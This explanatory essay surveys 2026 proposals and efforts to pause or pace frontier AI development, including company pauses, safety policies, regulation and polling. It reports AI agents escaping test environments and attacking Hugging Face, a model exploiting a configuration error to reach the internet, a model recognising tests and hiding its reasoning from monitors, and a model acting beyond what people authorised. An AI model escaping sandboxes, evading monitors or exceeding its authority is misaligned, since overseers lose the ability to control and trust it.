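A slowdown that binds only careful developers gives the others time to catch up. If only the United States imposed rules, the work might move to China. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would catch up in about a year if the United States stopped. Its members conclude that domestic rules can gain about a year at most, while an international agreement could gain decades.

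Secrecy could also make research less safe, because a hidden project could not have outsiders check its work and its leaders would be in a hurry. But it would have to recruit scarce experts secretly and get by with far fewer chips than a legal company. It would be dangerous mainly if it started near the frontier or if training had become much cheaper, which is an argument for pausing before models are very capable. Scher and colleagues add that once a dangerous model exists, controls must also cover running it, which takes far fewer chips than training it.

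### Would the leading companies benefit?

Critics suspect that Anthropic and OpenAI want rules because rules would protect them. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told the L.A. Times (*Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel as fears of*, 2026) that the two companies are now big enough to encourage regulation and control what it looks like, and so "prevent competition". Economists call it regulatory capture when a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees.

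A slowdown could entrench the leading companies, and the risk depends on the rule. Audits and risk reports cost a small company more, relative to its income, than a large one. A percentage cap on chips preserves the leaders' advantage, because 15% of a million chips is still ten times 15% of 100,000. A common limit on capability reduces that advantage by holding the leaders in place while the others catch up. The hardwired pause might entrench the leaders most, because nobody could train a rival to the approved models. The proposal warns that the developers could become "privileged monopolists" unless governments regulated them.

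Governments could exempt small developers and control what the owners of approved models charge. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, would reject any measure that puts more cautious companies at a systematic disadvantage or creates a regulator that could concentrate power in a few companies. They support preparing for a slowdown but are not sure that it would do more good than harm, partly because governments might carry it out badly. A proposal that serves a company's interests may still be right, but the company's self-interest is a good reason to have somebody else write the details.

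### How much surveillance would it take?

If a government can find every large cluster of chips and decide who may use them, it might use that power for purposes other than slowing AI research. Sastry, Heim and Belfield (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, warned that controls on compute could threaten privacy, harm the economy and centralise power.

Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement includes measures a government could abuse, such as tracking researchers. They reply that superintelligence would be worse, because if a private company built a system that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. They also note that governments already inspect nuclear facilities and restrict publication of some nuclear research. Their reply is most convincing to someone who thinks superintelligence is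 close. If it is decades away, governments would hold the new powers long before the danger they were meant to prevent.

Some plans would require much more surveillance than others. Auditing how a few companies use their chips would affect hardly anyone else. Detecting forbidden research could mean scanning people's conversations with AI models, an option that *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* considers. The AI Futures Project suggests that AI systems could do some of this work more privately than human auditors, because inspectors can wipe the systems' memory afterwards.

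A slowdown would become harder to enforce over time, because if algorithms kept improving, enforcement would eventually have to reach ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that policing home computers is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were.

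## What has happened when AI developers and governments tried to slow down?

In March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if companies did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio.

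No major laboratory announced a pause. In May Google said it was already training Gemini, which it later presented as better than GPT-4, and in July Musk launched his own AI company, xAI. Altman complained that the letter lacked technical detail, but he also said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, so the company may have complied without intending to. Nobody outside OpenAI could have checked what it was training.

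Amodei still thinks that a pause "made little sense" in 2023. The models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so he thinks safety researchers would have learned little from the extra time. He compares studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. That is a reasonable objection about research, but the pause proposed in the letter was also meant to give governments time to set up regulators and companies time to agree on safety rules, neither of which had to wait for better models.

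OpenAI itself soon suggested something close to what Amodei now calls pacing. In May 2023 it said that developers could agree to limit the growth of frontier capability to a certain rate per year, with a new international organisation to back up the agreement, but nobody ever set the rate.

The Future of Life Institute went much further in October 2025 with a new statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. More than 100,000 people signed it, from Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, but the leading companies continued their work.

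### Promises to stop later

Some companies promised to hold back if their models became dangerous enough. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, sorting models into safety levels and promising to define each level's requirements before building a model that reached the level below. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Anthropic broke that promise in May 2025 by releasing Claude Opus 4, its first level 3 model, without fully defining level 4. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic later said it had defined the capabilities that would put a model at level 4, but Obsolete noted that the company had not worked out the tests for early warning signs that the original policy also required.

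In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a more important promise, which was to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that under the new policy Anthropic would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. OpenAI had already made its safety requirements depend partly on what rivals did.

Both companies made their promises when the dangerous models were still hypothetical, and loosened them as those models came closer to being built. This suggests that voluntary promises to stop later are fairly unreliable. Even so, OpenAI paused some of its training within six months of a Transformer article headlined "The end of voluntary pauses", so the loosened promises don't show that the companies had given up on restraint.

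Anthropic also held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Tech Trenches, an opinion newsletter by a software developer, quotes Amodei as saying that the company probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. Of the 2026 delays by leading developers described here, this was the longest, though it restricted the model's release and not the research behind it. Despite the restriction, an unauthorised group got access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

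### What AI companies' employees asked for

In June 2026 Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. According to Quartz (2026), co-founder Jack Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro proposed a mechanism that would let developers and governments slow down together. It would have required nothing of Anthropic until others joined. Tech Trenches called this "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that at least one rival would always refuse.

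*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement in July, had a similar aim. It asked the American government to back international work on "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The 1,386 signatories wanted to make a slowdown possible, without yet asking anyone to slow down. They explained that competitive pressure keeps each company and country from slowing down alone.

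This was a much weaker request than the one in the 2023 letter, but it came from people closer to the work. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Some added comments in a personal capacity. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, thought only an international effort could work, and warned that a bad implementation could make things worse. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

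### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's first pause followed a break-in by its own AI agents. In mid-July, agents built on two OpenAI models left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework.

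On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It had also stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools on its research clusters until it had checked each kind of work. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer while it did smaller runs to see how the models behaved, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI later said it started the large run on 28 August.

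The company used the time to isolate its test environments and build a system meant to alert staff within 30 minutes when a model does something suspicious. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. It may also become less reliable. OpenAI found in 2025 that a model that knows people are watching its reasoning can learn to hide its intentions there, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack*. Brockman said OpenAI had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects for the wider security effort, Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports.

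OpenAI began releasing Astra in early September. According to Rodriguez, its testers had told the company they could not determine whether it was safe. Astra often recognised tests, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The August pause clearly improved security but did not give the testers a reliable way to judge the model.

The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This time OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and stopped using them internally with tools. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software, moved between machines and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed what they found, barred internet access during frontier training and resumed on 1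 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI described the restart in a post on 23 October, three weeks later.

METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI risk, had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year and found several new weaknesses. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

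OpenAI also shelved a release during the September pause. News came out on 28 September that it had halted GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because its own researchers had safety concerns. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what people had authorised it to do. The decision kept the model from customers, but OpenAI could still learn from having built it.

### Anthropic's essays and its delay

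In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, the attack on Hugging Face had shown him that a swarm of agents could pursue a goal nobody had given it. He feared that within six to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet, and he thought an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger.

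Dario Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with access much like an employee's, companies in democracies would agree on limits to the rate of progress, and governments would seek an understanding with China. Anthropic committed only to the first. Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", according to Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*, and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk posted that "Dario is right".

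None of this agreement obliged anyone to slow down. Amodei acknowledged that some of the most useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" without government help, presumably because competition law restricts deals between rivals to hold back their products. The heads of the three competing companies may therefore not have felt free to agree on a pace, even though they agreed in public that the industry was moving too fast.

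In November Anthropic went further on its own. Besides adopting the 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help build the next, it postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company also held back full internal use of one frontier model and recently paused the general release of new ones. Amodei said that no incident prompted the delay, which had let Anthropic move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. He will extend it if he is not satisfied by January.

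Altman and Brockman published their proposal for limits on superintelligence the same day. OpenAI complained that it was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards, and said its September pause had come at "a real competitive cost". It published figures on the perplexity of its models over time, as a step towards a common measure. But according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, the proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. The proposal relies on agreement between companies, whereas Amodei wants a law.

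| Measure in 2026 | What stopped | How long | What ends it | Could outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Tighter controls, judged by OpenAI | Hardly: the dates come from OpenAI |
| OpenAI, largest training run | The start of the run | Until 28 August | OpenAI's evidence from smaller runs | Hardly, for the same reason |
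| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | 11 days | Security fixes and a bar on internet access | Partly: evaluators had seen the systems but not verified the fixes |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Public release | Open-ended | OpenAI's decision | Yes for the release, no for internal use |
| Anthropic, pretraining | The start of the next model's pretraining | At least six weeks | Anthropic's satisfaction with its security and alignment work | Hardly: the dates come from Anthropic |
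| Anthropic, waiting period | Use of a new frontier model in capability research | 14 days per model | The end of the 14 days | Only if Anthropic lets someone inspect its records |

### What rivals did in the meantime

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's pause and ten days after Amodei had called for a slower pace. On 9 November, with its own pretraining on hold or about to be, Anthropic released two more models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

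Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article on a site that reposts news. Google said the last model, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an index of coding ability. In September, Logan Kilpatrick of Google said the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement", a process Amodei wants to slow.

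Release dates are an imperfect guide to the pace of training, because a company may finish training a model months before releasing it. Google could in principle have slowed its training in October and still released four models. But no company seems to have said it was slowing down because a rival had.

One measure that did spread was the promise to admit outside evaluators, which OpenAI matched almost immediately after Anthropic made it. This fits Amodei's theory that good practices put pressure on competitors. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. Evaluators are a nuisance and may see trade secrets, but they do not by themselves delay a model. Getting a rival to copy a practice that would make it fall behind is much harder.

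### Too small, or only for show?

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates how much time the 14-day rule would gain. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of recursive self-improvement from an AI that Anthropic can no longer stop. If each wait delayed progress by the full 14 days, the rule would gain 84 days. He considers this generous because there may be fewer than six generations and research would continue during each wait. The AI Futures Project forecasts a shorter delay of two to four weeks.

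Häggström's deeper objection is moral. Amodei wants a wait of 60 to 90 days but will not adopt one unless competitors have to do the same. Häggström thinks that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. He sides with those who want Anthropic and OpenAI to "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness", a position the blogger Scott Alexander has argued against. Raising awareness matters a good deal to this plan because stopping alone would delay frontier AI very little while rivals are close behind. Most of the benefit would have to come from the example's effect on public opinion, governments and other companies' employees. Glover described this sort of spiral, but nobody knows whether it would start.

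Amodei calls the 14 days a "first small step" and an experiment, and says Anthropic may lengthen the wait. He also argues that the six-week delay is substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both sides could be right, since six weeks is a lot to give up in a race that close but very little time to learn how to control a superintelligence.

Zvi Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it, a question Alexander had raised. Amodei's worry about authoritarian states would not apply to such a pause, so his only remaining reasons to oppose it would be his beliefs that AI is beneficial and that it can be built safely. If he would still oppose it, better verification or a treaty with China would not change his mind.

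Tech Trenches doubts that anyone can tell whether the delay is real. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. The 14-day rule has the same weakness, because Anthropic decides what counts as safety work and has not said that anyone will check its records. The newsletter quotes Amodei as saying that nobody should rely on self-regulation by big technology companies as "a complete solution". He was arguing for a law, but the remark also applies to his experiment.

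The newsletter also argues that the timing was convenient. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November after the largest initial public offering on record, which raised $81 billion. Amodei's essay came out 11 days later, and the shares rose 15.9% that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Earlier warnings from the company had also come around the time of product launches or fundraising.

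The criticism that outsiders could not see the delay is stronger than the criticism that it was conveniently timed. AI companies now launch products and raise money so often that almost any announcement will fall close to one of these events. The company was also being added to an important stock index that day, which forces some funds to buy its shares, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. The newsletter itself reports that Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed on 26 October. Anthropic listed the delay among the risks to investors and warned that safety measures could slow it relative to competitors. A company can face legal action for a false statement in a prospectus, so Anthropic probably did move the date. The threat of legal action provides some outside check, but a court case could take years to verify a six-week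 pause.

Other critics think the proposals go too far or give power to the wrong people. The technology analyst Ben Thompson called the September plan unrealistic and said it was mostly geared to political control of AI. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who could shut it down (Freedom Bunker). A voluntary pause at least avoids that problem, because it gives nobody power over anyone else.

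### What governments have done

The employees had asked the American government for help in July. But in late September President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and vowed never to "stifle" AI, CBS News and the Associated Press reported.

Trump did support some oversight. On 29 September he and the heads of six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to deal with the risks. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Its one advantage over every pause so far is that it covers several rivals at once, but it does not limit how fast any of them may develop AI.

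The United States and China also began to talk about AI. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the American government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a series of talks that it called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. Amodei welcomed the hotline, which might prevent a dangerous misunderstanding by letting a government find out whether an attack by AI agents was deliberate. These steps are well short of an agreement to pace development, but arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union also included a hotline, set up in 1963, years before the two countries limited their arsenals.

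Legislation has not got much further. Amodei's November essay sets out principles for a law, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, but Tech Trenches points out that it names no bill text, sponsor or committee for that limit. A much milder draft bill, which Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, became public in October. It would have allowed only the Commerce Department to ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have overridden state rules on disclosing risks and reporting incidents, which critics said would weaken a California law that Anthropic had endorsed. An Anthropic policy official said the company would change that part. Amodei now says states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas.

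The difference between the October draft and the November essay may mean that Anthropic asks for less in private than in public, as the newsletter suspects. But the company may simply have changed its position, or thought a modest bill had a better chance. Either way, a threshold of imminent harm would do little about loss of control, because a judge's order might come too late once the harm was imminent.

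The bills Amodei supports by name are the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. They concern exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, so they would slow Chinese developers but not American ones. As of early December 2026, no government appears to have limited how fast a company may develop frontier models, and no treaty does so.

### What the public wants

Politicians who wanted to set such a limit would probably find the public receptive. Rodriguez says two-thirds of Americans, across the political spectrum, think AI is moving too fast. She doesn't give the wording of the question, and people can think a technology is moving too fast without wanting the government to slow it.

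Gallup asked a more useful question in spring 2025, because it made people choose between safety rules and speed. Among American adults, 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly", while 9% wanted AI developed as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer such rules. But the question combined safety with data security, which is popular in its own right, and it did not mention China.

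The Future of Life Institute published a poll of 2,000 American adults with its 2025 statement. In the poll, 64% said developers should either wait until superhuman AI is proven safe and controllable or never build it, and only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. The institute campaigns for a prohibition, so its choice of question deserves some suspicion. The 64% also combines people who would accept superintelligence once it is safe with people who would never accept it. Almost nobody in this debate would say developers should build something they know to be unsafe, so the disagreement is over what would count as proof of safety.

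These polls make it hard to argue that the American public would reject a slowdown outright. They are much weaker evidence of how long support would last if a slowdown delayed a cancer drug or let a Chinese company take the lead.

### How much of a lead will a company give up?

The companies' own pauses in training lasted 11 days, two weeks and at least six weeks. All are shorter than the few months that usually separate the leading American companies, so none has yet required a company to give up its place at the front permanently. It is also unclear whether either company paused mainly to slow the field. Both were fixing security problems, which was in their own interest because a stolen model or another attack by their agents would be very expensive for them.

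This is still evidence that competition does not make all restraint impossible. OpenAI stopped work on its most valuable models twice in two months, with rivals close behind and no law requiring it to. But those rivals did not have to stop, and the companies that paused could resume whenever they chose. Anthropic's decision in January will be a harder test if its security work is unfinished, because a longer delay would start to reduce any lead it has while Google and OpenAI keep training.
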